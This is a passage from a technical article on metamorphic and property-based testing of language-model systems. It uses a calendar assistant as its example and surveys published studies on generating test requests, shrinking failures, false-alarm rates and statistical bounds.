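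Published relations are much less varied than this. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language software, and catalogued 191 relations across 24 tasks, such as translation and question answering. At least 117 of them (61%) require plain equivalence. Six more require equivalence except in the word the tester replaced, and 21 require a difference. The rest include a few union relations and some that specify a direction, for example that adding positive text should make a sentiment score more positive.

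Equivalence probably dominates because it requires little knowledge of the task. Paraphrasing a request should leave the output unchanged whether the program translates, summarises or books appointments, whereas a union or reversal relation depends on what the program does. Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their own system.

### From CheckList and MT-Teql to current methods

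Two projects from 2020 established this kind of testing for language software. Both predate today's language models, so the failure rates they reported are mainly of historical interest.

The first is CheckList, a method and tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. Testers using it list the abilities a language program needs, such as handling names or negation, and test each in up to three ways. Minimum functionality tests use simple examples with known answers. Invariance tests are equivalence relations. Directional expectation tests specify how the output may change.

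Ribeiro and colleagues used metamorphic relations to test commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate whether a text is positive or negative. In tweets addressed to airlines, replacing one place name with another, such as Cuba with Canada, should not affect the rating, but it did in 7.0% of cases for Microsoft, 20.8% for Google and 14.8% for Amazon. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive. Google's service failed this directional test 34.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's and 5.0% for Amazon's.

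The worst failures came from tests with known answers. All three services misjudged at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." So the relations were useful on unlabelled data, but they did not replace simple labelled examples. In a separate study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who did not, and found almost three times as many bugs.

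The second project, *MT-TEQL* (Ma and Wang, 2020), is closer to the calendar assistant because the models it tests output structured queries. It defines 12 equivalence relations for these text-to-SQL models. Four change the question, for example by adding "tell me" at the start or replacing "average" with "mean". The other eight change the database's schema (the description of its tables and columns) in ways that should not matter to the question, such as shuffling the columns, renaming an irrelevant one or splitting a table in two.

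Ma and Wang generated 62,430 tests from 1,034 questions in Spider, a standard benchmark. Averaged over five models, the query changed in 2.9% of tests. The rate was 23.3% for synonyms, between 4.6% and 7.4% for changes to the opening words, and at most 5.1% for any schema change. Ma and Wang compared the queries clause by clause instead of running them. This could flag two equivalent queries as different, but they found no such case when they checked 500 violations by hand. Some of the synonym violations may still be false alarms, because the list of synonyms includes "the amount of", which Ma and Wang acknowledge can mean either a sum or a count.

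A model could be inaccurate despite the low overall rate. SyntaxSQLNet answered only 22.4% of the benchmark's questions correctly, yet its query changed in 3.2% of tests. Most of its wrong queries evidently stayed the same when the question or schema changed, and an equivalence relation cannot detect an error that both runs share.

Ma and Wang also retrained two of the models on transformed examples. This reduced the inconsistency of one, IRNet, from 4.0% to between 1.9% and 2.4%, depending on how they selected the examples, and barely changed its accuracy.

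Later work on text-to-SQL covers language models and a wider range of relations. *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (2025) uses one set of relations to find references to nonexistent tables or columns, and another to find faulty logic such as a wrong comparison range. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting*, rewrite the user's question in several ways, run all the resulting queries and check the results for equivalence, subset or superset relations. In one example, a user asks about orders placed in 2024. The model's query looks for dates equal to "2024", finds none, and returns an empty list, which the user might well believe.

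To limit false alarms, Lin and colleagues report an error only if most of the relations fail. This protects against a single bad rewrite, but with the six calendar relations it would miss all eight faults in the table, since each violates only one relation. Lin and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing rewrites that target the most likely errors for each question. Other researchers have extended relations to whole conversations, in which a tester can shuffle, remove or duplicate turns, as Zheng and colleagues describe.

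All of these methods depend on transformations that change the meaning only as intended. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show that replacing a single word can violate this condition. Given "My car has four wheels", a model correctly concluded that the speaker owns a car. When they replaced "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the model answered "Unknown". This was also correct, since the vehicle might not be a car, but an equivalence test would have reported a violation.

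Their solution is to transform a logical formula before translating it into English. "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", which is logically equivalent. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, similarly start from a correct SQL query and have a model write new questions for it. They needed the correct queries to measure accuracy, which fell from 77.1% to 66.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

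A developer without stored answers can use the technique by first choosing an action, such as moving event 41 to Thursday at 2pm, and then writing several requests for it. The requests are all written to mean the same thing, although a mistake in the English could still change what one of them means.

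## How can a generator produce requests, and what can be checked on them?

Every metamorphic test starts from a source request that somebody has to supply. Property-based testing automates this step. The tester describes the valid inputs in code, and a program generates as many as the tester wants and checks the same condition on each one.

### Generator, check and shrinking

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, treat a property as a statement about all the inputs *X* of a program *f*:

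∀*x* ∈ *X*: pre(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

Here pre(*x*) means that *x* is a valid input, and *P* is a condition on the input and output together. For the calendar assistant, the input again includes the date and the calendar, and the output includes the action and the changed calendar.

Nobody can run every *x*, so a property-based test samples them. It needs a generator, which draws the inputs, and a check, which evaluates *P* on each one. The check can be a metamorphic relation, in which case the generator supplies the source requests. This example tests a sorting function with Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python:

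```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))   # in order
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)                # same elements
```

The first line is the generator, which draws lists of integers, including the empty list and lists with negative or repeated numbers. Hypothesis tries 100 of these lists by default. The second assertion catches functions that drop elements.

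Suppose the function drops repeated numbers, and the test first fails on [12, −7, 305, 12, 88, 0]. Hypothesis then shrinks the list by trying smaller variants and keeping any that still fail. It ends with [0, 0], which makes the cause much easier to see.

QuickCheck shrinks a value directly, using a function that lists smaller versions of it. Testers write that function for their own data types, and if they write it carelessly, it can turn a valid meeting into one that ends before it starts. Hypothesis instead simplifies the random choices that the generator made and reruns the generator, so it only tries inputs that the generator could have produced.

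A generator that produces invalid inputs causes false alarms. If it picks a meeting's start and end times separately, about half its meetings will end before they begin. Picking a start time and a length avoids the problem.

### Drawing sentences and checking general conditions

The simplest way to generate requests is to draw sentences without recording what they mean. A grammar can do this. It is a set of rules, each of which replaces a symbol with one of several alternatives:

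```
request → verb event "to" day "at" time
verb    → "move" | "shift" | "reschedule"
event   → "my dentist appointment" | "lunch with Ana"
day     → "Thursday" | "tomorrow" | "10 December"
time    → "3:30pm" | "15:30" | "half three"
```

These rules produce 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 requests. A language model can also write requests, which vary more but are harder to control. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) generates requests in ordinary language to find faults in the tool descriptions that language-model agents rely on. It checks for runtime errors and incorrect responses.

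*Language-Based Protocol Testing* (Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller, 2025) used a grammar to test GPT-4.1 through its API. Each prompt required the model to adopt a persona, write a report on a subject, and avoid a given sequence of characters. The grammar assembled the subject from a verb, an adjective, a noun and a place. The test checked that the subject appeared in the response and that the forbidden sequence did not.

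The tests covered every combination of grammar rules up to five levels deep. But Liggesmeyer and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4.1 broke either condition, so the experiment shows that a grammar can supply requests for such a test, but doesn't show that the test finds faults. The conditions are also crude, because a page of nonsense passes if it contains the subject and a good report fails if it rephrases the subject.

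They used a more informative check on an ordinary web service that returns film quotes. Each generated request asked for a specific number of quotes, and the response had to contain exactly that many. A calendar test could do the same with "Show me my next three meetings", as long as the calendar holds at least three upcoming meetings.

### Conditions that need no reading of the request

The conditions below concern the assistant's action and the changed calendar. They apply to any request, including one that the tester has never read.

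| Condition | A fault that violates it |
|---|---|
| Every action has valid arguments | The assistant tries to move an event to 33 November |
| The calendar changes as the action specifies | The assistant calls `move_event` but never saves the move |
| Events that the action does not name stay the same | Moving the dentist appointment deletes lunch with Ana |
| The user has permission for every change | The assistant edits a colleague's read-only calendar |
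| A search changes nothing | Looking up an invitation also accepts it |

To check the third condition, the test copies the calendar before the request and afterward compares every event except the one in the action. Repeating meetings need an exception, because moving a whole series changes events that the action may not list one by one. The test has to read permissions from the calendar system's records, because the assistant could be wrong about what the user is allowed to do.

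Liggesmeyer and colleagues found a fault of the second kind in lightftp, a conventional file-transfer server. When a client sent a command to stop encrypting the data channel, the server returned a success code but kept encrypting.

These conditions detect damage, but meeting them is little evidence that the assistant understood the user. An assistant satisfies all five even if it moves the dentist appointment to the wrong Thursday or refuses every request.

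The last condition doesn't catch an assistant that books an appointment when the user asks "Do I have the dentist on Thursday?", because the condition applies only to searches and the assistant's action was a booking. If the generator produces only questions, the tester can catch this error by requiring that the assistant never change the calendar, whatever action it chooses.

### Choosing the action before the sentence

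As in a metamorphic test, a generator can choose the action first and word it afterwards. It then knows the whole meaning of the request, so the test can check that the assistant recovers the action, or at least produces the same calendar:

```python
@given(calendars(min_events=1), st.data())
def test_move(cal, data):
    event = data.draw(st.sampled_from(cal.events))
    start = data.draw(free_starts(cal, event))
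    request = data.draw(wordings(cal, event, start))
    expected = [e.at(start) if e == event else e for e in cal.events]
    assistant(cal, request)
    assert same_events(cal.events, expected)
```

Suppose the generator draws Monday 7 December 2026 as today's date and a calendar with the dentist on Tuesday at 10am and lunch with Ana on Wednesday. It picks the dentist appointment to move and a free slot on Thursday at 3:30pm. The function `wordings` then picks a verb, a phrase for the day and a phrase for the time, which might give "Shift my dentist appointment to half three on Thursday". The expected calendar comes from the chosen event and slot, so nobody has to interpret the sentence. An assistant that doesn't recognise "half three" as a time fails the test.

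The phrases combine into far more requests than anyone would store as fixtures, but a person can review the phrase lists in a few minutes.

Researchers who produce training data for language models also start with the function call and then generate the request. *GOAT* (2025) prompts a model with a function call to get an instruction that would lead to it. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) choose a function, then its arguments one at a time, and then have a model write the request. They report that calls and requests agree better this way than when the request comes first. They also had test sets in mind, and give a calendar assistant as an example of a system that needs varied requests for a few functions.

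#### Errors in the wording step

The expected answer is only as good as the wording. In the calendar test, `wordings` can go wrong in several ways:

- It may turn 3:30am into "half three", which almost any user would mean as the afternoon.
- It may write "my dentist appointment" when the calendar contains two.
- It may write "Thursday" for a slot on 17 December, ten days away.

In each case a sensible assistant does something other than the chosen action, and the test raises a false alarm. `wordings` therefore receives the calendar as well as the event and the slot, and it has to leave out any phrase that would be ambiguous on that date and in that calendar.

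Other wording errors hide faults. If a coding agent writes both the assistant and `wordings`, it may build the same misreading into both, such as taking "half three" to mean 2:30, or leave the same phrases out of both. The list of phrases should therefore come from someone else, or from requests that real users have typed.

A language model that writes the requests makes further mistakes, such as dropping the time or adding a detail that isn't in the action. While developing their method, Greenstein and colleagues typically found that 20% to 50% of the raw items at a given stage failed automatic checks or informal review. They added a second model to judge whether each request justified its function call, and fed the reasons for rejection into the next round. A manual review of 100 requests that passed the filters found them about as correct as those in two established datasets.

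A strict filter can remove some of the most useful tests, because different language models may well misinterpret the same requests. For example, if the judge doesn't interpret "half three" as 3:30, it rejects a valid request, and the assistant is never tested on it.

Rewording a request exposes failures that testing a single phrasing would miss. Xiong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Properties for Property-based Testing of Mobile Apps*, built a tool that uses a language model to turn a written description of an app's behaviour into test code. The tool produced the right code for 95.2% of 124 descriptions. A different model then wrote 1,180 rewordings of the same descriptions, and accuracy fell to 87.6%. Some of the drop may come from rewordings that changed the meaning.

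#### Requests that the assistant should not carry out

A generator that starts from valid actions produces only requests that the assistant can fulfil. The tests of lightftp had the same limitation. The grammar produced valid commands and exercised less of the error-handling code than a tool that mutates recorded traffic. To test the calendar assistant's refusals and questions, the generator can make an action incomplete or invalid before wording it as a request. If it removes the day from a booking, the assistant should ask for one. If it changes the date to 30 February, the assistant should reject it.

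*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates requests systematically for language-model agents that call functions. For each argument of a function, a model lists classes of valid values, classes of invalid values, and ways to leave the value out or make it vague. The model then writes one request for each class and rewords it in ways that keep the intent but are likely to cause the agent to make mistakes.

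They illustrate the three kinds of failure with a smart lock:

| Request | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Let Tom in for an hour from 10am tomorrow | Used the date 29 February 2022, which does not exist |
| Give a guest access every week, which the lock cannot do | Granted permanent access |
| Give a guest access "tomorrow", with no times | Granted access for the whole day |

Across 80 functions, Feng and colleagues counted the classes in which they could cause at least one error within five attempts. For an agent running GPT-4o-mini on email and task-list functions, they caused an error in 64.0% of the valid classes, 57.3% of the invalid ones and 74.0% of the underspecified ones. The method searches for difficult wordings, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. GPT-4o-mini is also now an old and small model.

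The classes also need human review. In an example for a bill-payment function, the model listed 06/15/2025 as an invalid date because the function requires 2025-06-15, but an assistant that silently converts the date has done what the user wanted.

### Sequences of requests

Some faults appear only after several requests. Suppose the assistant keeps an index of events by start time but doesn't update it when the user moves an event. "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday at 3:30pm" works, and all tests that send only one request pass. But if the user then types "Cancel my 3:30 on Thursday", the assistant finds nothing to cancel.

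To catch this, the generator draws a list of actions, words each one as a request and sends them all to the same assistant. The test also keeps its own model of the calendar, which can be a plain list of events. For each request, it applies the intended action directly to the model, then checks that the assistant's calendar matches. The generator also uses the model to pick actions that are possible next, so it never asks the assistant to cancel an event that an earlier request removed.

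Xiong and colleagues write each property as a precondition, an interaction and a postcondition. In a file manager, for example, if a folder is on the screen and the user taps it, the app must open that folder. The testing tool generates long sequences of taps and other events, and checks the property when the precondition holds. A calendar property could require that, if the calendar holds exactly one event called "Dentist" and the user asks to cancel it, that event disappears and the others stay.

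Purely random sequences can take a long time to reach an interesting state. When Liggesmeyer and colleagues tested a file-transfer server, random choices took three hours to cover the whole grammar, while an algorithm that steered towards untried paths took about eight minutes.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that targets the points where an agent must check something before it acts. AgentEval first explores a customer-service agent through conversation and maps what the agent does. One map shows an airline agent that asks "Shall I go ahead and cancel reservation Z7GOZK?" and cancels only after the customer agrees. AgentEval then generates conversations that lead to this point and depart from the normal path, for instance by answering "yes" before the agent has asked, or by insisting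 on a cancellation that the agent has just refused.

On four such agents, the tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct checks per agent, with false-alarm rates of 0.03 to 0.07. AgentEval has access only to the conversation, so it cannot detect a booking change that the reply doesn't mention. The developer of a calendar assistant can catch such changes by inspecting the calendar after each turn.

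*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, generates requests on both sides of a rule. For example, one banking agent may change an account only after the customer has correctly given two of four personal details. *AdaT²* would test it with one customer who gives two details correctly and another who gives only one. Across four kinds of agent, between 62.7% and 83.3% of the generated tests were valid and checked for behaviour that the agent's instructions, code or documents defined. When the researchers planted eight faults in each of two agents, the tests found all eight in the airline agent and four in the retail agent.

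AdaT² infers the rules from the agent's responses during exploration and assumes that the agent usually follows them. If the agent always ignores a rule, AdaT² may never infer it. A developer who has the written policy can generate both kinds of request directly from it.

### Why a sentence is hard to shrink

When a number is removed from a list to be sorted, the right output is still the remaining numbers in order, but removing words from a request can change what the right output is. Suppose the assistant fails on "Move my dentist appointment to half three on Thursday". A shrinker that deletes words might try "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday". The assistant keeps the appointment at 10am, which is reasonable, but the test still checks for 3:30pm and reports a failure. The shrinker then accepts the shorter sentence, although it no longer contains "half three", the phrase that caused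 the fault.

To simplify a failing request, the generator can shrink the choices behind it and write the sentence again. A failing test might have a calendar with 24 events and the request "Could you please reschedule my quarterly budget review with Ana to half three on 10 December?" The generator can remove the other 23 events, shorten the title, drop "Could you please" and replace "10 December" with "Thursday", and the assistant still fails. Replacing "half three" with "3:30pm" makes the failure disappear, so "half three" stays. The reduced test has one event in the calendar and the request "Move A to half three on Thursday".

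Hypothesis does most of this shrinking without extra code, because it shrinks the generator's choices. The tester only needs to put the plainest phrase first in each list, since Hypothesis shrinks toward earlier options. Shrinking works less well when a language model words the requests, because the model may write a completely different sentence after one event is removed from the calendar. Requests built from fixed templates are easier to shrink, and a tester can use them to investigate a failure first found with a freely worded request.

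### What a run without failures rules out

Suppose the assistant passes every one of *n* generated tests. If its true failure rate on requests from this generator is *p*, and the draws are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 passes, the failure rate is below about 3%. After 3,000 it is below about 0.1%.

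This bound applies only to requests that the generator can produce. Let *c* be the share of real requests that it represents. In the worst case the assistant fails on all the others, so the overall failure rate is at most

*c* × 3/*n* + (1 − *c*).

With *n* = 3,000 and *c* = 0.7, this is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3, or about 30%.

| Tests passed, with no failures | *c* = 0.7 | *c* = 0.95 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
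| 100 | 32.1% | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 30.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0003% |

A hundred passing tests from a generator that covers 95% of real requests give a much better guarantee than a million from one that covers 70%. Once a few hundred tests have passed, adding phrases to the generator usually improves the guarantee more than running it for longer.

The bound also assumes that, within the covered share, generated and real requests have the same distribution. Suppose the generator produces "half three" once in 10,000 requests, but 5% of the covered requests from users in Dublin contain it. A sample of 3,000 generated requests will probably miss the phrase, and an assistant that always fails on it would appear to have a failure rate below 0.1%.

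Language models make this mismatch likely because they tend to produce common values. Greenstein and colleagues found that US dollars dominated the currencies in an existing dataset, and they warn that a model asked for stock symbols may return little besides Apple's. Their remedy is to choose values and sentences that differ from those already in the collection. This should increase *c*, but it makes the draws dependent and rare phrases more common than they are among users. The 3/*n* formula therefore no longer strictly applies. Hypothesis has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it avoids repeating inputs and sometimes builds new ones from old ones.

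What counts as a failure depends on what the test checks. If it checks only that other events stay the same, 3,000 passes put an upper bound on how often the assistant damages other events, but not on how often it books the wrong day. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests claims in research papers, applies a stricter standard to passing samples. It instructs a language-model judge to classify a property as inconclusive, not as true, when a sample merely contains no counterexample.

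A developer can estimate *c* from users' logs. If the generator could have produced 140 of 200 requests drawn at random from the logs, or close equivalents of them, *c* is about 0.7, and the developer can use the other 60 to decide which phrases to add. Before release there are no logs, and existing collections of requests are a poor substitute. Feng and colleagues examined 60 test cases for an email-sending function in Agent-SafetyBench, a published set of tests for language-model agents. The cases covered only 11.1% of the classes of valid values and 6.7% of the classes of invalid values. These percentages are not estimates of *c*, because a few common classes may account for most of what users type.

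## How many real faults do metamorphic tests find in language systems, and how many alarms are false?

A metamorphic test can report a violation because the program gave a wrong answer or because the test itself was faulty. The most extensive experiment on how often each happens comes from Cho and colleagues, who applied 36 relations from their catalogue to three language models: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. They ran about 561,000 tests on four tasks:

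- Question answering: answer a question from a passage, or reply "unknown".
- Natural language inference: decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.
- Sentiment analysis: score how positive a text is.
- Relation extraction: say how two people or things in a text are related.

Cho and colleagues prompted the models directly, so their results are about language models, not agent-built software. For each task, they drew 1,000 examples from a labelled dataset. They used ordinary code to make simple changes to the examples, such as typing errors, and the language model Hermes 2 to make changes that depend on meaning, such as paraphrases.

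*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes a testing tool, gives an example of a typical fault. A text stated that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked which features glaciers form. The text doesn't say, and GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown". When the tool added extra spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

On average, 18% of the tests in the main experiment ended in a violation. The rate was lowest for question answering (12%) and highest for relation extraction (32%). Among the models, GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%).

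Violation rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, partly because some relations are much stricter than others. One with a rate near zero requires only that, when sentence A implies B and B implies C, the model not call A and C contradictory. Two of the three possible answers satisfy it. The relation at 80% swaps two entities and requires the opposite answer. For example, if a model says Charles I is the father of Charles II, it must answer "son" when the names are swapped. Cho and colleagues list this relation among those with many violations and few false alarms.

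Paraphrasing the input led to a violation in 17% of tests, and adding typing errors led to one in 21%. Repeating the input unchanged also led to a violation in 10% of tests, so rewording cannot be the cause of every violation.

### Three causes of false alarms

Cho and colleagues examined three violations from each combination of model, task and relation (they give the total as both 937 and 967). About 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms.

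The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the meaning. One relation requires the same answer after a misspelling, but the misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" A model's failure to understand the altered question is not a fault. In a calendar request, a random typo could turn "Tuesday" into "Thuesday", which might equally be a misspelling of "Thursday".

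Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may properly raise its sentiment score, but the same kind of substitution would not change the correct answer to most questions. Some relations require the answer to change, and for these a false alarm occurs when the transformation changes the input too little.

Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) had already run into this problem in *METAL*, which tested the older models PaLM, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They built 273 relations for six tasks from 13 kinds of change, and some of the changes produced gibberish. One synonym replacement turned a question about what is bad for the body into "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?"

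Gibberish produces many violations, so ranking relations by violation rate alone would favour the worst transformations. Hyun and colleagues therefore used

effectiveness = violation rate × quality of the transformed text,

where quality is mainly the similarity between the transformed text and the original. A transformation with a 50% violation rate and a quality of 0.4 scores 0.20, less than one with a 30% rate and a quality of 0.9, which scores 0.27. Hyun and colleagues did not check by hand which violations were real.

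False alarms can also occur when the comparator fails to recognise that two answers are equivalent. In question answering, 31% of false alarms occurred because the comparator treated "unknown" and another phrase with the same meaning as different answers.

The third cause of false alarms is a question with several correct answers. Asked how Charles I and Charles II are related, a model might answer "son" once and "successor" the next time. Both are right, but they differ in meaning, so a comparator that checks for the same meaning should report a mismatch. Such cases made up 24% of the false alarms in relation extraction. Similarly, a calendar assistant might move an appointment to 2pm after one request for "Thursday afternoon" and to 2:30 after another.

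The false-alarm rate varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. In natural language inference, where the model chooses one of three fixed labels, the comparator caused none of the false alarms. The false-alarm rates that Cho and colleagues collected from earlier studies of metamorphic tests on language software ranged from 0% to 57%. Their own average was 38%, so language models do not seem to have made the problem much worse.

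### How many wrong answers the relations miss

Because the datasets had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether each source answer was correct. This sorts the tests into four groups:

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

(The figures are rounded and add up to 101%.)

The source answer was wrong in 37 of every 100 tests. The relation was violated in 10 of those 37 (27%) and in 11 of the 64 tests with a correct source answer (17%). A violation is therefore only a modest sign that the source answer is wrong.

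Cho and colleagues describe the 11% as faults that the labels missed, because the error is probably in the follow-up answer, which had no label. Finding such faults is an advantage of the method, but some of the 11% must be false alarms.

The results for each task suggest that even 27% is too favourable:

| Task | Source answers wrong | Share of these that the relation flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 24% | 13% |
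| Natural language inference | 29% | 21% |
| Sentiment analysis | 18% | 28% |
| Relation extraction | 87% | 34% |

In relation extraction, the dataset often lists several valid relations for a pair of entities. Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the label, so many of the answers they counted as wrong were probably right. In question answering, where this problem is smaller, the metamorphic relations flagged only about one wrong answer in eight. They presumably missed most of the rest because the model made the same mistake on both inputs.

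### The work of reviewing 1,000 tests

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 metamorphic tests and the average rates from this study apply:

- violations to review: 1,000 × 0.18 = 180
- real faults: 180 × 0.62 ≈ 112
- false alarms: 180 − 112 = 68

Reviewing the alarms at two minutes each takes six hours, more than two of them spent on false alarms. Judging the 1,000 source answers directly at the same speed would take 33 hours and find far more of the wrong answers, but fewer per hour.

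The 112 real violations come from fewer than 112 separate bugs, because several relations can use the same source request, and a single weakness, such as poor handling of misspelled names, can cause violations of many of them.

The 62% is also less certain than it looks, because the reviewed sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation. A developer's violations come mostly from the relations that fail most often. Suppose there are only two relations, A and B, each used in 500 tests. A is violated in 5% of its tests and B in 31%, which again makes 180 violations. The table shows two cases in which a balanced sample would put the share of real faults at 62%:

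| Share of A's violations that are real | Share of B's violations that are real | Real faults among the 180 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 75 | 42% |
| 34% | 90% | 148 | 82% |

A developer can estimate what share of violations are false alarms by reviewing a few dozen drawn at random from the full set, and then drop or repair the relations that cause the most false alarms.

False alarms matter less when a team uses the tests to detect changes. Terragni suggests running the same tests whenever the model or the prompt changes and comparing the violation rates. A garbled follow-up request will often cause a false alarm both before and after the change, so it has little effect on the comparison.

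### Results on newer models

GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 are now old, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Two other studies give some idea of what has changed.

The first is *LGMT*, in which Zhou and colleagues transform a logical formula before turning it into English. They gave six models a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. Each model took 3,091 tests based on 20 kinds of relation, all of which require the same answer for the original and transformed versions. One relation uses "or" to add an obvious falsehood to the conclusion, as in "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one", which doesn't change whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

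Violation rates ranged from 20.8% to 29.4%, higher than the average in the older study, although the tasks and relations are too different for a direct comparison. Rearranging, repeating or adding premises caused the fewest violations (16.3%). Violations were most common when the conclusion changed (33.8%) or when arbitrary symbols replaced meaningful names (33.1%), but few users would type anything like the harder examples.

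Checks found 5 false alarms among 360 sampled violations (1.4%). In four, the English version no longer matched the formula, and in the fifth, the software parsed the model's answer incorrectly. But GPT-5.4 screened the sample first, and people checked only the 54 violations it flagged. If GPT-5.4 missed any mistranslations among the other 306, the true rate is higher.

The relations flagged 38% of GPT-5.2's wrong source answers, a share calculated from the published figures. Violations occurred in 26.8% of tests, including 16.5% where the source answer was correct. The other 10.3% had a wrong source answer, compared with 26.7% of tests that had a wrong source answer overall.

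| Model | Source answers correct | Violation rate | Share of wrong source answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | 20.8% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 | 65.4% | 25.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9% | 24.7% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 22.1% | 29% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4% | 29.4% | 50% |

These shares are higher than the 21% for natural language inference in the older study, which also used three fixed labels. Even so, the relations missed at least half of the wrong answers from every model.

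The second study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), covers the strongest current models, but it is not a metamorphic test because every question has a known answer. It uses 136 families of four closely related prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but the chance of getting all four prompts in a family right four times each averaged only 85.8%.

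When one of the twelve best models failed any prompt in a family of four, it usually failed just one and answered the other three correctly every time. This is encouraging for metamorphic testing, which works best when a model gets one version of a request wrong and a related version right. However, Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that some model had failed, more than half of the prompts include images, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. They had also planned a category for dates, times and calendars, but none of its families passed their quality checks.

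#### False alarms when models rarely err

As models become more accurate, false alarms can make up a larger share of violations. An equivalence relation can reveal a real fault only if at least one of the two answers is wrong, so if a model errs on a share *e* of requests, at most 2*e* of the tests can reveal one. With *e* = 3%, that is at most 60 tests in 1,000. A bad transformation can still cause a false alarm when the model makes no mistake. If the 68 false alarms from the earlier calculation remained, real faults would make up at most 60 of 128 violations, or 47%.

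Whether the false alarms would remain depends on the quality of the rewording. Valid variants are hard to write. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 prompt families after an audit for ambiguous wording, variants that altered the task, wrong reference answers and grading problems. But current models probably paraphrase better than Hermes 2 did. In an audit for *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that call tools, GPT-5.4 compared 196 reworded texts with the originals and classified the intent as preserved. This is only one model's judgement of text that a model wrote.

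### Stable answers can be wrong

A model can have a low violation rate and still be inaccurate. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 19 problems from mathematics, economics and the natural sciences. Each model answered eight versions of each problem once, for a total of 152 answers per model. The versions included the original, a paraphrase, one with the facts in a different order, and one in a business setting.

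They scored an answer by the similarity between its text and a reference solution. An answer counted as stable if its score differed by less than 0.05 from the score for the original problem:

|score(transformed) − score(original)| < 0.05.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly stable by this measure. It can also miss a change from a right answer to a wrong one, because two solutions that differ only in the final number have very similar text.

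Qwen3-30B was the most stable of the seven models, and 79.6% of its answers were stable, but it ranked fourth on similarity to the reference solutions, with 0.514. Hermes-4-70B had the highest similarity, 0.667, but the second-lowest stability, 50.7%. A developer who chose by stability alone would not have picked the model whose answers were closest to the reference solutions.

de Zarzà and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less robust, but their stability figures give this little support. Of the three model families with two sizes, only Qwen3 fits the claim. The larger Hermes model was more stable than the smaller one (67.1% against 50.7%), and so was the larger gpt-oss model (64.5% against 27.0%). With 19 problems and one run each, differences between models may also be partly chance. One of the eight transformations, which adds a contrast with another scenario, does not strictly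 preserve meaning either, and it lowered the score of every model.

Zhou and colleagues provide a clearer example of accuracy and consistency moving in opposite directions. When they asked DeepSeek Reasoner to reason step by step, its accuracy on the source questions rose from 61.8% to 72.4%, but its violation rate also rose, from 20.7% to 29.4%. A team that tracked only the violation rate would have rejected this improvement. The share of tests in which both answers were wrong and the relation still held fell from 29.4% to 13.9%, so the tests detected more of the model's remaining errors.

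### Results for programs that produce actions

Comparing the calendar assistant's actions and calendars exactly should remove most false alarms caused by the comparator. The supporting evidence is indirect. The comparator caused no false alarms in natural language inference, and only one of the 360 violations that Zhou and colleagues sampled came from a misread answer. Terragni expects a similar benefit when the output is program code, which a machine can compile and run.

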